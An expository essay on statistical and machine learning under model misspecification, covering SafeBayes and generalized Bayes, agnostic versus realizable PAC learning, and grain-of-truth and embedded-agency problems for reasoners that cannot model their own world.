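In the control, standard Bayesian averaging worked very well. With uneven noise, its squared error was about three times the best achievable until about 100 observations. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to regressions with more and more inputs, and its predictions were overconfident. It eventually recovered, but took much longer when the learner could use up to 100 inputs instead of 50. Raising this limit made practically no difference in the control. Grünwald and van Ommen infer, but have not proved, that the learner would never recover with unlimited inputs. They do show that a leading consistency theorem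 for wrong models does not apply to that case.

The failure occurs because an average of regressions can imitate noise whose variance changes with the input. A regression with too many inputs can partly fit the noise in the observations, so it needs a smaller noise variance than the true function does. Many different regressions do this about equally well. They agree at zero, where half of the data lie, and disagree elsewhere, so their average is narrow at zero and wide away from it, like the data, although each regression has the same width everywhere. Halving the standard deviation of the prediction at zero lowers the log loss on each point there by 0.69 nats, which offsets a lot of bad fitting elsewhere.

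Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a low log loss corresponds to a short code for the data. In one run, the mixture's total log loss after about 90 observations was at least 30 nats below that of the best single distribution. If the data came from a hypothesis p drawn from the prior, a gap this large would be almost impossible. The ratio P(data)/p(data), where P is the mixture, averages at most 1 when p generates the data, so by Markov's inequality it reaches e^K with probability at most e^(−K). For K = 30, that is less than one in ten trillion.

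Hypercompression also undermines the minimum description length answer to the puzzle about false hypotheses. On that view, a high posterior probability means that a model compresses the data well, which makes sense even if the model is false. But the short code in this experiment belongs to a mixture that resembles no member of the model, so according to the supplementary material, the code length does not measure what the model alone can do.

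The problem persists on a smaller scale if the easy points vary slightly instead of lying exactly at zero. One commonly recommended prior prevents it when half of the points are easy, but not when the share is somewhat larger. AIC, BIC and several forms of cross-validation also had severe problems. In preliminary work, Rianne de Heide found similar overfitting in daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and in air pollution data from London. The problem is therefore not limited to artificial examples, though two data sets are too few to show how common it is.

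### Raising the likelihood to a power

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen recommend is to weaken the likelihood. In generalized Bayes, the posterior is proportional to

prior × likelihood^η

where the power η, or learning rate, is usually between 0 and 1. With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner never moves from the prior.

Let p0 again be the closest distribution in the model. The repair works if, for every p in the model,

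E[(p(X)/p0(X))^η] ≤ 1

where the average is over the true distribution q. Learning theorists call this the central condition. To see what it does, replace each p by the function q(x)(p(x)/p0(x))^η. The condition says that each of these functions has a total of at most one. They are therefore probability distributions, apart from some missing probability that one can assign to an outcome that never occurs. The function for p0 is q itself, so this new model contains the truth. And if the learner applies the ordinary Bayes' rule to the new model, the factors of q and p0 cancel, leaving exactly the generalized posterior of the old one. Consistency theorems for correct models then apply.

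In the normal-mean model with true mean 0 and variance v, p0 is N(0, 1). For p = N(μ, 1), the average in the condition is

exp(ημ²(ηv − 1)/2)

which is at most 1 when η ≤ 1/v. If the true variance is 4, η has to be ¼ or less. At η = ¼ the posterior variance is 4/n, which also happens to give the credible interval its correct width.

Convex models satisfy the condition at η = 1. If p and p0 are in the model, so is (1 − t)p0 + tp for every t between 0 and 1. Since p0 has the lowest expected loss in the model, moving from p0 towards p cannot reduce the loss. The derivative of the expected loss at t = 0, which is 1 − E[p/p0], is therefore at least zero, so E[p/p0] ≤ 1.

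For distributions p close to p0, the condition is related to Watanabe's relatively finite variance. Let f = log(p0/p). Expanding e^(−ηf) to second order in the condition E[e^(−ηf)] ≤ 1 gives approximately E[f] ≥ (η/2)E[f²]. A smaller η allows more chance variation in the loss.

Raising the likelihood to a power η below 1 slows learning. The data count for less because η multiplies the log-likelihood, and the guaranteed rate of convergence worsens by a factor of about 1/η. A power slightly below 1 can be worth the slowdown even when the model is correct. In infinite models, the usual consistency proofs at η = 1 need complicated conditions in addition to enough prior probability near the truth. Tong Zhang showed in 2006 that the prior condition alone is enough for any η below 1.

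In a regression with uneven noise like Grünwald and van Ommen's, the condition holds for η up to ½ if the noise variance is fixed at its best value. If the learner also estimates the variance, the condition fails for every positive η unless the variance has a lower limit, a problem their account understates. Half of the outcomes are exactly zero, and a distribution with a tiny variance gives them an enormous density, which pushes the average above 1. Grünwald and van Ommen do note that the argument still works, with modifications, when no positive η satisfies the condition.

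### How SafeBayes chooses the power

The largest safe η depends on the unknown q. Choosing the η whose predictive distributions had the lowest cumulative log loss on the sample fails under hypercompression, because the averaged predictions that cause the problem also have low log loss. This method therefore selects an η near 1.

Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm changes the order of two operations. It tries η = 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8). For each value it goes through the data in order:

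1. It computes the generalized posterior from the observations so far.
2. It computes the log loss of each distribution in the model on the next observation.
3. It averages these losses, weighted by the posterior, and adds the result to a running total.

The method selects the η with the lowest total loss. The posterior average of the individual distributions' losses is low only if most of the posterior is on good distributions, whereas the loss of their averaged prediction can be low even when every distribution is bad. A second version uses the loss of the distribution at the posterior mean of the parameters, which is also inside the model.

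In the regression experiment, both versions of SafeBayes soon settled on the right four inputs. With uneven noise, they needed about twice as many observations as in the control to reach a given error, as one would expect when half of the observations carry almost no information. In the control, they did slightly worse than standard Bayes. Someone who only wants a low log loss has no reason to use them. Up to about 100 observations, the standard mixture had a lower log loss than the best member of the model. SafeBayes loses that advantage but produces better coefficients and more reliable estimates of its own error.

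SafeBayes has weaker support from theory than from simulations. Its convergence theorem requires that the ratio between any two densities in the model be bounded, a condition that normal distributions violate. The theorem also covers an average of the posteriors at all sample sizes so far, not the final posterior. The chosen η can also depend on the order of the data.

In later work, the choice of η depends on what the learner wants. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, learn η from held-out data, because giving it a prior and updating it on the same data as the other parameters has no justification. They offer two scores. The first is the probability that the posterior for the parameters gives to the whole held-out set, and it favours posteriors that cover the closest parameter. The second measures how well the held-out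 observations are predicted one at a time. When a learner combines a trusted data set with a suspect one, they also consider applying η only to the suspect data, which are ignored at η = 0 and used fully at η = 1.

The two scores can disagree because η barely affects prediction in large samples. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 result by McLatchie and co-authors that, for any bounded η, the predictive distribution approaches that of the maximum likelihood estimate. In the normal-mean model with true variance 4, lowering η from 1 to ¼ improves the expected log loss by about 0.043 nats at 100 observations but by only 0.00045 at 10,000. The same change doubles the width of the credible interval at both sample sizes. Predictive scores are therefore a poor way to choose η when the sample is large and the interval matters.

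### What no single power can fix

No positive η satisfies the central condition when two different distributions tie for best. The average of log(p/p0) is then zero, so by Jensen's inequality the average of (p/p0)^η exceeds 1 for every positive η. In the two-hypothesis example, a smaller η slows the posterior's swings between the hypotheses but does not stop them. The condition also fails for every fixed positive η in Watanabe's curve model, because that model violates relatively finite variance.

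Raising the likelihood to a power does not change the target either. Under the central condition, the generalized posterior still concentrates on the distribution in the model that is closest to the truth in KL divergence, however large its approximation error. For example, regression with normal noise still finds the mean, even when the goal is to minimize absolute error, which requires the median. Replacing −log p(data|w) in the variational formula with the loss of interest fixes this and gives a Gibbs posterior. But if the best predictors for squared and absolute error differ, one posterior cannot concentrate on both, and Grünwald and van Ommen list handling several such goals as an open problem.

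A single learning rate also cannot correct the posterior's spread for every parameter at once. Jewson describes methods that adjust the curvature of the log-likelihood so that the posterior's covariance matches the sandwich formula. These methods solve a different problem from SafeBayes. In the regression with uneven noise, the standard posterior is centred on bad coefficients, and a sandwich correction would widen it without moving the centre.

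Finally, weakening the likelihood cannot help a learner whose prior excludes the good hypotheses. Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas (2025), in *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification*, instead replace the other term of the variational formula, KL(ρ‖prior), which is infinite if ρ puts weight where the prior has none. They use a divergence that never exceeds some limit M, such as the total variation distance. If a better region lowers the loss by Δ per observation, moving ρ there lowers the objective once nΔ exceeds M, whatever the prior. Under conditions on the loss and the allowed posteriors, they prove convergence at a rate just slower than 1/n. With the KL penalty, updating in two batches gives the same answer as updating once, but the learner generally loses this guarantee with a bounded divergence.

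## Classification with and without a perfect rule in the class

The learners so far have predicted probabilities. Sorting email often requires only a label, spam or not spam, and much of learning theory studies rules that assign such labels. A rule h assigns a label, 0 or 1, to every input x, and its error rate is the probability that h(x) differs from the true label y. The learner has a class of rules and a sample of independent examples (x, y), and tries to find a rule with a low error rate.

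### Realizable and agnostic learning

In classification, a problem is realizable if some rule in the class has an error rate of zero. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) requires only that the class contain rules with error rates arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose each rule gives label 1 to inputs at or above some finite threshold and label 0 to the rest, the true label is always 0, and the inputs follow a normal distribution. Every rule has a positive error rate, but raising the threshold brings that rate as close to zero as desired, so the problem is realizable only under the second definition.

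Having a perfect rule in the class is different from having the true distribution in the model. If a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, a model that includes the flipping can contain the true distribution, yet every rule errs at least 20% of the time. Conversely, if a straight line separates the two labels perfectly, the problem is realizable for straight lines, but logistic regression can only approach the true distribution because it always gives both labels some probability.

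In 1984, Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework for studying how many examples are enough to guarantee a good rule. In the realizable version, the learner must return a rule with an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every realizable distribution. The number of examples may depend on ε, δ and the class, but not on the distribution. Agnostic PAC learning does not assume that the class contains a perfect rule. For every distribution, with the same probability, the learner's error rate must be at most L* + ε, where L* is the lowest error rate in the class.

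The agnostic guarantee is relative to the class because no absolute guarantee is possible. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove a "no free lunch" theorem in *Understanding Machine Learning*. If a learner is trained on fewer than half as many examples as there are possible inputs, there is a problem that some rule solves perfectly but on which the learner has at least a 1/7 chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more.

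### Sample sizes for a finite class

Suppose the class has 1,000 rules and the goal is ε = 0.01 with 95% confidence. The learner picks a rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample.

In the realizable case, the perfect rule makes no mistakes, so the learner's choice makes none either. A rule with an error rate above 0.01 gets through n examples without a mistake with probability at most 0.99^n, which is below e^(−0.01n). The probability that any of the bad rules gets through is therefore at most 1,000 e^(−0.01n). This falls to 0.05 at

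n = ln(1,000/0.05)/0.01 ≈ 990

In the agnostic case, even the best rule h* makes mistakes, so the learner has to rely on estimated error rates. If every rule's error rate on the sample is within ε/2 of its true value, the chosen rule ĥ is good enough:

error of ĥ ≤ sample error of ĥ + ε/2 ≤ sample error of h* + ε/2 ≤ L* + ε

By Hoeffding's inequality, one rule's sample error misses its true value by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−nε²/2). Adding this up over 1,000 rules and setting the total to 0.05 gives

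n = 2 ln(2 × 1,000/0.05)/0.01² ≈ 212,000

The logarithms in the two formulas are nearly equal, so the gap comes from dividing by ε² instead of ε. In the realizable case, the learner can eliminate a rule after one mistake, and a rule that errs 1% of the time makes a mistake about once in 100 examples. In the agnostic case, the learner must compare two error rates, and chance can hide a small difference, as in the near tie between two wrong normal distributions. If two rules always give opposite labels and err 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the worse one still makes fewer mistakes in 16% of samples of 10,000 examples.

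For infinite classes, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d takes over the role of the logarithm of the number of rules. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a line have d = 1, because no threshold can give label 1 to the left of two points and 0 to the right one. Upright rectangles in the plane have d = 4. In their review of known results, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, give the optimal sample sizes, up to constant factors, as

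(d + log(1/δ))/ε when realizable, and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² when agnostic

Choosing the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training data achieves the agnostic rate. In the realizable case, this method can need more examples by a factor of log(1/ε), and so can any other method that must return a member of the class. Combining rules avoids this factor, for example by taking a majority vote among rules fitted to resampled data.

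### Noisy labels and missing rules

The word "agnostic" covers two different problems. The Bayes rule predicts whichever label is more probable given x, and no rule has a lower error rate. Writing B for its error rate,

L* = B + (L* − B)

The first part comes from noise in the labels, and the second is the approximation error of the class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the example of predicting whether a papaya is tasty from its colour and softness, with rectangles as the rules. Two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, which raises B. The tasty papayas may also fill a region that is not a rectangle, which raises L* − B. *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice, 2026) gives both causes as reasons why real data are rarely realizable. The case L* = B, which allows any amount of noise, is the closest counterpart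 in classification to a true distribution that lies inside a parametric model.

How much each cause matters depends on how often good rules disagree. An example on which two rules agree doesn't help compare them, because both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a rule's error rate is ε higher than the best rule's, and the two disagree on a share D of examples. After n examples, the difference in their number of mistakes averages nε, with a standard deviation of about √(nD). The learner therefore needs on the order of D/ε² examples to tell them apart.

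If L* is small, D must be small too, because wherever two rules disagree, one of them is wrong. D is therefore at most L* + (L* + ε). The required sample size is then of order L*/ε² + 1/ε, which changes smoothly from the agnostic rate to the realizable rate as L* falls. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) constructs a learner with the best possible rate at every fixed L*. The learner cannot simply choose the rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample, because *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) shows that this rule can fall slightly short of that rate.

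D is also small if the Bayes rule is in the class and the noise is never close to even. Under Massart's noise condition, the more probable label leads the other by at least some margin m at every input. Any rule that departs from the Bayes rule there loses at least m, so D is at most ε/m and the sample size is of order 1/(mε). (The inequality ε ≥ mD has the form of Watanabe's relatively finite variance, with error rates in place of log loss.)

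Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, turns these limits on D into sample sizes. For 1,000 rules, ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, they are:

| The true situation | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|
| A rule in the class is perfect | 990 |
| The Bayes rule is in the class, and chance flips 20% of labels | 4,000 |
| The best rule in the class errs 2% of the time | 10,600 |
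| The best rule in the class errs 20% of the time | 82,000 |
| Anything at all | 212,000 |

The best error rate is 20% in both the second and fourth rows, but the guarantee in the second row needs only a twentieth as many examples. Evenly spread noise adds little to the number of examples needed as long as the class contains the right rule.

Having the Bayes rule in the class is not enough without a limit on the noise. If 50.5% of labels are 1 whatever the input, and the class consists of "always 0" and "always 1", the Bayes rule is in the class but the learner still needs on the order of 1/ε² examples. Tsybakov's noise condition is an intermediate assumption that allows the labels to be close to even, provided that this is rare. For example, if the share of inputs where the lead is below t is at most proportional to t, then D is at most of order √ε, and the learner needs on the order of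 1/ε^1.5 examples.

*Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* (Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) shows that a learner allowed to abstain can reach nearly the realizable rate for every distribution, when each abstention counts as slightly less than half a mistake. Where two rules disagree, exactly one is wrong, so they average half a mistake there. If an abstention counts as 0.4 of a mistake, abstaining on such an input saves 0.1 compared with that average. So when two rules are nearly tied and disagree often, abstaining where they disagree is better than following either one. When they rarely disagree, they are easy to compare.

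### When the labels have no noise

*The sample complexity of agnostic learning under deterministic labels* (Ben-David and Urner, 2014) points out that, with enough recorded features, the input may almost fully determine the true label, even if the rule that determines it is not in any known class. When the label is fully determined, B = 0 and all of L* is approximation error. Whether this is easier than learning from noisy labels depends on the diameter of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its rules disagree.

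The class consisting of the two rules "always 0" and "always 1" has infinite diameter if there are infinitely many inputs. Suppose the true rule gives label 1 to 50.5% of inputs in a pattern too irregular to recognize. If no input occurs twice, the sample looks like tosses of a slightly biased coin, although each input determines its label. The learner again needs on the order of 1/ε² examples, and Ben-David and Urner prove that this holds for every class of infinite diameter.

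If the diameter K is finite, the learner can memorize the labels in the sample. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues choose the rule in the class with the fewest mistakes, but use the memorized label for any input that appeared in the sample. The resulting classifier usually lies outside the class, which can be essential to keeping the sample small. Ben-David and Urner found classes for which about d/ε examples are enough, but learners that must return a member of the class need on the order of d/ε².

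For a class of two rules, the memorizing learner needs at most

8 (K^(1/3) ln(4/δ)^(2/3) + 2 ln(4/δ))/ε

examples. With K = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, this is about 28,400, compared with 87,600 from the standard agnostic formula. Above K of about 53,000, the standard formula gives the smaller number. For larger classes and fixed confidence, the new bound is of order K^(1/3)d^(2/3)/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier work had K/ε. The authors also construct classes for which no learner can improve on the new rate by more than such factors.

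The cube root comes from a compromise that an adversary has to make. To create a hard problem, the adversary spreads a total probability q over K rare inputs and gives one label a lead of γ among them, so that choosing the wrong rule costs qγ = ε. The learner can succeed in two ways:

- Work out which label leads. This takes about 1/γ² rare examples.
- Memorize about γK of the rare inputs, which makes up for choosing the wrong rule.

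A larger lead γ makes the first way easier and the second harder. The adversary does best when the two are equally hard, which happens at γ = K^(−1/3). Rare inputs make up a share q = ε/γ of the sample, so the learner needs on the order of K^(1/3)/ε examples in total. With K = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the adversary gives the rare inputs a total probability of 10% and assigns the same label to 55% of them.

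This reduction in the number of examples is unavailable for most modern data. Two rules that disagree on every 64-bit number have K = 2^64, and the bound for the memorizing learner improves on the standard one only when ε is below about 0.00000015. Images and texts have far more than 2^64 possible values. In the worst case, then, learning without a perfect rule in the class takes as many examples as learning with severe noise.

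### Learning curves for a fixed distribution

A PAC guarantee has to hold for the worst distribution at each sample size, and that distribution can change as the sample grows. When all the data come from one fixed distribution, the error may fall much faster than the guarantee implies.

For a finite class of N rules that includes a perfect one, let g be the smallest error rate among the imperfect rules. The probability that any imperfect rule fits all n examples is at most N(1 − g)^n, so the expected error falls exponentially with n. Without a perfect rule, let g be the gap between the best error rate and the next one. The probability of choosing a worse rule is then at most Ne^(−ng²/2), which also falls exponentially. For small g, the exponent is roughly proportional to g in the first bound and to g² in the second, the same difference as between ε and ε². With g = 0.01, the first bound falls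 by a factor of e about every 100 examples and the second every 20,000.

Bousquet and colleagues worked out the possible rates for all classes in the realizable case, and Hanneke and Moran (2026) did the same without assuming realizability in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*. The rates depend on whether the class has an infinite Littlestone tree or an infinite VCL tree (for Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone). In a Littlestone tree, each node is an input with one branch for each label, and for every finite path from the root, some rule in the class agrees with the labels along it. In a VCL tree, each node is a group of inputs with a branch for every labelling of the group, and the groups get larger with depth.

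| Class | Error, realizable | Error above L*, agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Infinite, no infinite Littlestone tree | e^(−n) | slightly slower than exponential |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, no infinite VCL tree | 1/n | slightly faster than 1/√n |
| Infinite VCL tree | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |
| *Worst distribution at each n, finite VC dimension* | *1/n* | *1/√n* |

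The first four rows leave out constants that depend on the distribution. Thresholds on the real line belong in the third row. They have an infinite Littlestone tree that starts at ½, continues to ¼ or ¾ depending on the label, and keeps halving the interval forever. Thresholds on the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … belong in the second row, because a single label of 1 leaves only finitely many possible thresholds.

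A class can be learned fast in this sense even if its VC dimension is infinite. Suppose the inputs are divided into blocks of 1, 2, 3, and so on points, and each rule gives label 1 to some points of a single block and 0 to everything else. The VC dimension is infinite because the rules can label any block in every way. But one example with label 1 identifies the block and leaves finitely many rules. The class therefore has no infinite Littlestone tree, and the error falls exponentially in the realizable case.

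The constants in the exponential rates depend on the unknown distribution, so a learner cannot use the theorem to work out how many examples it needs to make the error small.

### Turning a realizable learner into an agnostic one

The two kinds of PAC learning differ in sample size, but a class of yes-or-no rules that allows one also allows the other. The classic proofs went through uniform convergence, the property that a large enough sample estimates every rule's error rate well at the same time. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, give a direct construction that works with any realizable learner:

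1. Draw a set of inputs without labels, and a separate set of labelled examples.
2. Label the first set in every way that some rule in the class would, and run the realizable learner on each version.
3. Return the output that makes the fewest mistakes on the labelled examples.

One of the labellings in step 2 is the one given by the best rule, h*. Since h* fits those labels perfectly, the realizable learner probably returns a rule that disagrees with h* on at most ε/2 of inputs. That rule's error rate is at most L* + ε/2. Step 3 is the agnostic problem for a finite class.

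For thresholds with ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, about 880 unlabelled inputs are enough for the second step. Thresholds can label these inputs in only 881 of the 2^880 possible ways. Choosing among the 881 resulting candidates takes about 890,000 labelled examples by the standard formula, so almost all the data are used to compare candidates rather than to find them.

The construction also works where uniform convergence fails. Take inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the class contain "always 1" together with every rule that gives label 1 to only finitely many points. In the realizable case, one example is enough. If its label is 1, the learner outputs "always 1". Otherwise it outputs "always 0", which is wrong on at most finitely many points. Uniform convergence fails because, when the truth is "always 1", the rule that gives label 1 to exactly the sampled points makes no mistakes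 on the sample but is almost always wrong on new inputs, however large the sample. The method of Hopkins and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares only the two outputs of the realizable learner.

Other requirements can carry over in the same way, with some adjustment. Differential privacy, for example, requires that changing one person's record barely alters the distribution of the learner's output. The construction by Hopkins and colleagues needs public unlabelled data. *Private Realizable-to-Agnostic Transformation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Li, Wang and Ye, 2025) treats all the data as private and converts a private realizable learner into an agnostic one using about d/ε² extra examples. This number is roughly what agnostic learning needs without privacy, and it doesn't grow as the privacy requirement becomes stricter.

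### Where the equivalence fails

*From learnable objects to learnable random objects* (Anderson and Benedikt, 2025) reports from earlier work that a class of real-valued functions can be learnable in the realizable case but not in the agnostic one. Suppose that for each set S of whole numbers, the class has a function whose value at x is ¾ if x is in S and 0 otherwise, plus a tiny amount whose digits encode all of S. One exact observation identifies the function. If the observations lose those final digits, no function in the class fits exactly, though the right one is still very close. Each observation then shows only whether one number is in S, so no fixed sample size is enough for every distribution of inputs.

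Agnostic learning is also computationally harder, even when it needs few examples. If some flat boundary separates two groups of points perfectly, linear programming can find one quickly. If none does, finding the boundary with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. The construction by Hopkins and colleagues doesn't remove this difficulty, because it runs the realizable learner once for each labelling the class can produce. For 20,000 points in general position in 100 dimensions, flat boundaries can produce more than 10^270 labellings. Hopkins and colleagues add that a fast conversion from realizable to agnostic learning would break standard cryptographic assumptions, even if the learner could return rules outside the class.

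The same problem arises in online learning, where examples arrive one at a time and may come from an adversary. The standard conversion uses a realizable learner that makes at most M mistakes when some rule is perfect. It creates one simulated expert for each set of at most M rounds, and that expert treats the learner's predictions as wrong in exactly those rounds. One expert reproduces the best rule's labels exactly, and a weighting scheme does nearly as well as that expert. With M = 5 and 1,000 rounds, there are about eight trillion experts. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) points out that many of these experts follow labellings that no rule in the class could produce.

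For some classes, no program can convert a realizable learner into an agnostic one. Kalociński and Steifer (2025), in *Computable universal online learning*, construct a class that a program can learn online with finitely many mistakes when the labels fit the class, but that no program can learn agnostically. This is possible because a realizable learner may run forever on labels that fit no rule, while an agnostic learner must give an answer whatever the labels are. Realizable and agnostic learning by a program are equivalent for classes whose rules a program can list one by one, which include most classes that people use.

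Boosting is a practical case where the difference in computing time matters. It combines many weak rules, each slightly better than guessing, into an accurate one. The best-known method, AdaBoost, relies heavily on realizability. With n examples, it calls the weak learner on the order of log(n)/γ² times, where γ is the weak rules' advantage over guessing. That is about 900 calls for 10,000 examples and rules that are right 60% of the time. Da Cunha and colleagues give the first agnostic method that needs close to the fewest possible examples and runs in time polynomial in n with everything else fixed. However, their bound on the number of calls is on the order of n^(k+3), where k is the number of examples the weak learner needs. For k = 20 and 10,000 examples, this bound is on the order of 10^92 calls.

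## Reasoners that cannot include the true world among their hypotheses

A learner whose class contains no perfect classification rule can still use the best rule in the class. A reasoner that has to act may be worse off, because its world always contains the reasoner itself and can contain other reasoners. This can make it impossible for the reasoner's hypotheses to include the true world.

### A grain of truth

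Game theorists encountered this problem when studying how players learn about each other. A strategy specifies what a player does after every possible history of play. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) considered players who repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs and respond optimally to private beliefs about their opponents. If those beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, the players eventually predict future play accurately and come close to playing a Nash equilibrium.

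The prediction half follows from the bound on a Bayesian mixture's log loss. If a player gives the opponent's true strategy a prior probability of 0.001, their total excess loss over that strategy is at most 6.9 nats. The expected excess in each round is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so it must shrink to zero for the total to stay finite. On average, at most 691 rounds have a divergence above 0.01 nats. If the true strategy is not on the player's list, the excess over the best listed strategy can be negative in some rounds and positive in others, so the bound no longer guarantees that the predictions converge.

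Small sets of strategies can meet the condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then to defect forever. Once someone has defected, the best response is to defect from then on. Before that, a player may do better by defecting just before the opponent does. In both cases the best response is another strategy of the same kind, so both players' beliefs can be right.

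A larger set of hypotheses may be impossible to learn. In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose Ann follows a definite rule and can learn to predict every rule on her list of Bob's possible rules. Bob could work out what Ann's rule will show and show the opposite, and Ann would then lose every round. But if this rule of Bob's were on her list, she would learn to predict it and then win nearly every round. Both can't happen, so either the rule is missing from her list or she can't learn it, even though it is hardly more complicated than her own.

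Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that in many repeated games, if players' beliefs satisfy a diversity condition, each player chooses a strategy that the opponent was certain would not occur. Nachbar (2005) extended the result to a larger class of two-player games. *Fixed points in mortal population games* describes a related theorem by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, in which rational players who are uncertain about the payoffs almost never learn to predict each other.

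These theorems do not rule out all Bayesian learning. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy they consider possible. They can do this in an important class of games that includes coordination games, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, where nobody gains from being unpredictable.

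### A universal predictor that is not on its own list

One might try to escape by putting every possible pattern on the list. Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, from the 1960s, comes close. Feed random bits to a universal computer, one that can run any program, and let M(z) be the probability that its output begins with the string z. As Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, write it,

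M(z) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over the shortest stretches of input p that make the computer print z. Strings with short explanations therefore get high probability. If a program of 1,000 bits computes some way of predicting, Solomonoff's method loses at most about 1,000 bits more than that program in total, on any data.

Troiani and Murfet connect this to the learning coefficient λ. They build a single program that draws a parameter from a Bayesian model's prior and then draws data from the model. The program can store the parameter only to finite precision, so it refines the parameter as it runs, keeping the error in log loss at step t below 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, or 1.64 nats, so the probability the program gives any string is within a factor of 5.2 of the Bayesian model's. The total log loss of Solomonoff's method therefore exceeds the model's free energy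 by at most a constant. Under Watanabe's conditions, this means the method benefits from a small λ without needing the model to be specified in advance. The free energy plus the constant is only an upper bound on the loss, since some other program may explain the data much better.

No program can compute M, and no computable method could do the same job. Given any computable predictor, a short program can run it and always print the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor then loses at least one bit on every observation of a computable sequence. A predictor that learns every computable sequence must therefore be uncomputable, so it is not on its own list of computable hypotheses. If two such predictors play a game with each other, each is outside the other's hypotheses, as Ann and Bob were.

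### An agent smaller than its world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that the same trouble affects any agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Their contrast is with someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game and can hold all of it in mind. The argument has five steps:

1. The agent is part of its world, so it is smaller than the world.
2. An exact model of the world must describe the agent in every detail, including the model inside it.
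3. A model that describes something in every detail is at least as big as the thing.
4. The agent therefore can't store even one exact model, let alone the large collection that Bayesian updating starts from.
5. Bayesian learning's guarantees of finding the truth assume that the truth is in that collection, so they don't cover this agent.

One objection to the third step is that a description can be much smaller than what it describes, and it can also describe itself. A few lines of code can generate a trillion digits of π, and a program can print its own complete text. If the world has simple laws and a simple initial state, a small part of it could hold an exact description of the whole.

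An agent with 100 bits of memory has 2^100 possible states, so it can represent at most 2^100 different worlds. If its surroundings have 200 bits, that is fewer than one in 10^30 of the possible surroundings. No agent can represent every possible world larger than itself, but if its world is orderly, the true one might still be among those it can represent.

Demski and Garrabrant grant that an agent could know the true physics and the initial conditions, but they argue that this isn't enough to have a hypothesis in the Bayesian sense. Updating requires the probability that each hypothesis gives to the next observation, and a compact description doesn't supply that probability until someone calculates it. If the only way to calculate it is to simulate the world step by step, the simulation has to include the agent running it, and it will never produce the probability before the observation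 happens. Predictions can also change what they predict. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a mapmaker who has to draw the final route of an unfinished road, while the builders look at the map and build the road somewhere else.

I would therefore rest the case on the agent's limited computation, which holds up, rather than on its limited storage, where the argument begins. An agent may hold the true hypothesis but be unable to work out what follows from it. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty, and ordinary probability theory handles it badly. No computable assignment of probabilities can respect all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, so an agent that updates on theorems as it proves them starts with no correct hypothesis, and its beliefs can swing wildly.

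The bound on prediction still holds without realizability, but nobody has a comparable guarantee for actions. The standard example is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealized agent that chooses actions by their expected reward under a Solomonoff prior. Demski and Garrabrant report that AIXI's optimality results all assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, and that nobody knows how well it does otherwise.

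### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

One way to restore the grain of truth is to give every reasoner access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A program submits another program, an input and a number p, and asks whether the probability of a certain output is above p. The oracle answers yes if it is above and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

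The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will print A with probability above one half, then print B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes half of the time, the program prints A half of the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answer. For programs that never finish, the oracle consistently assigns the missing probability to some output.

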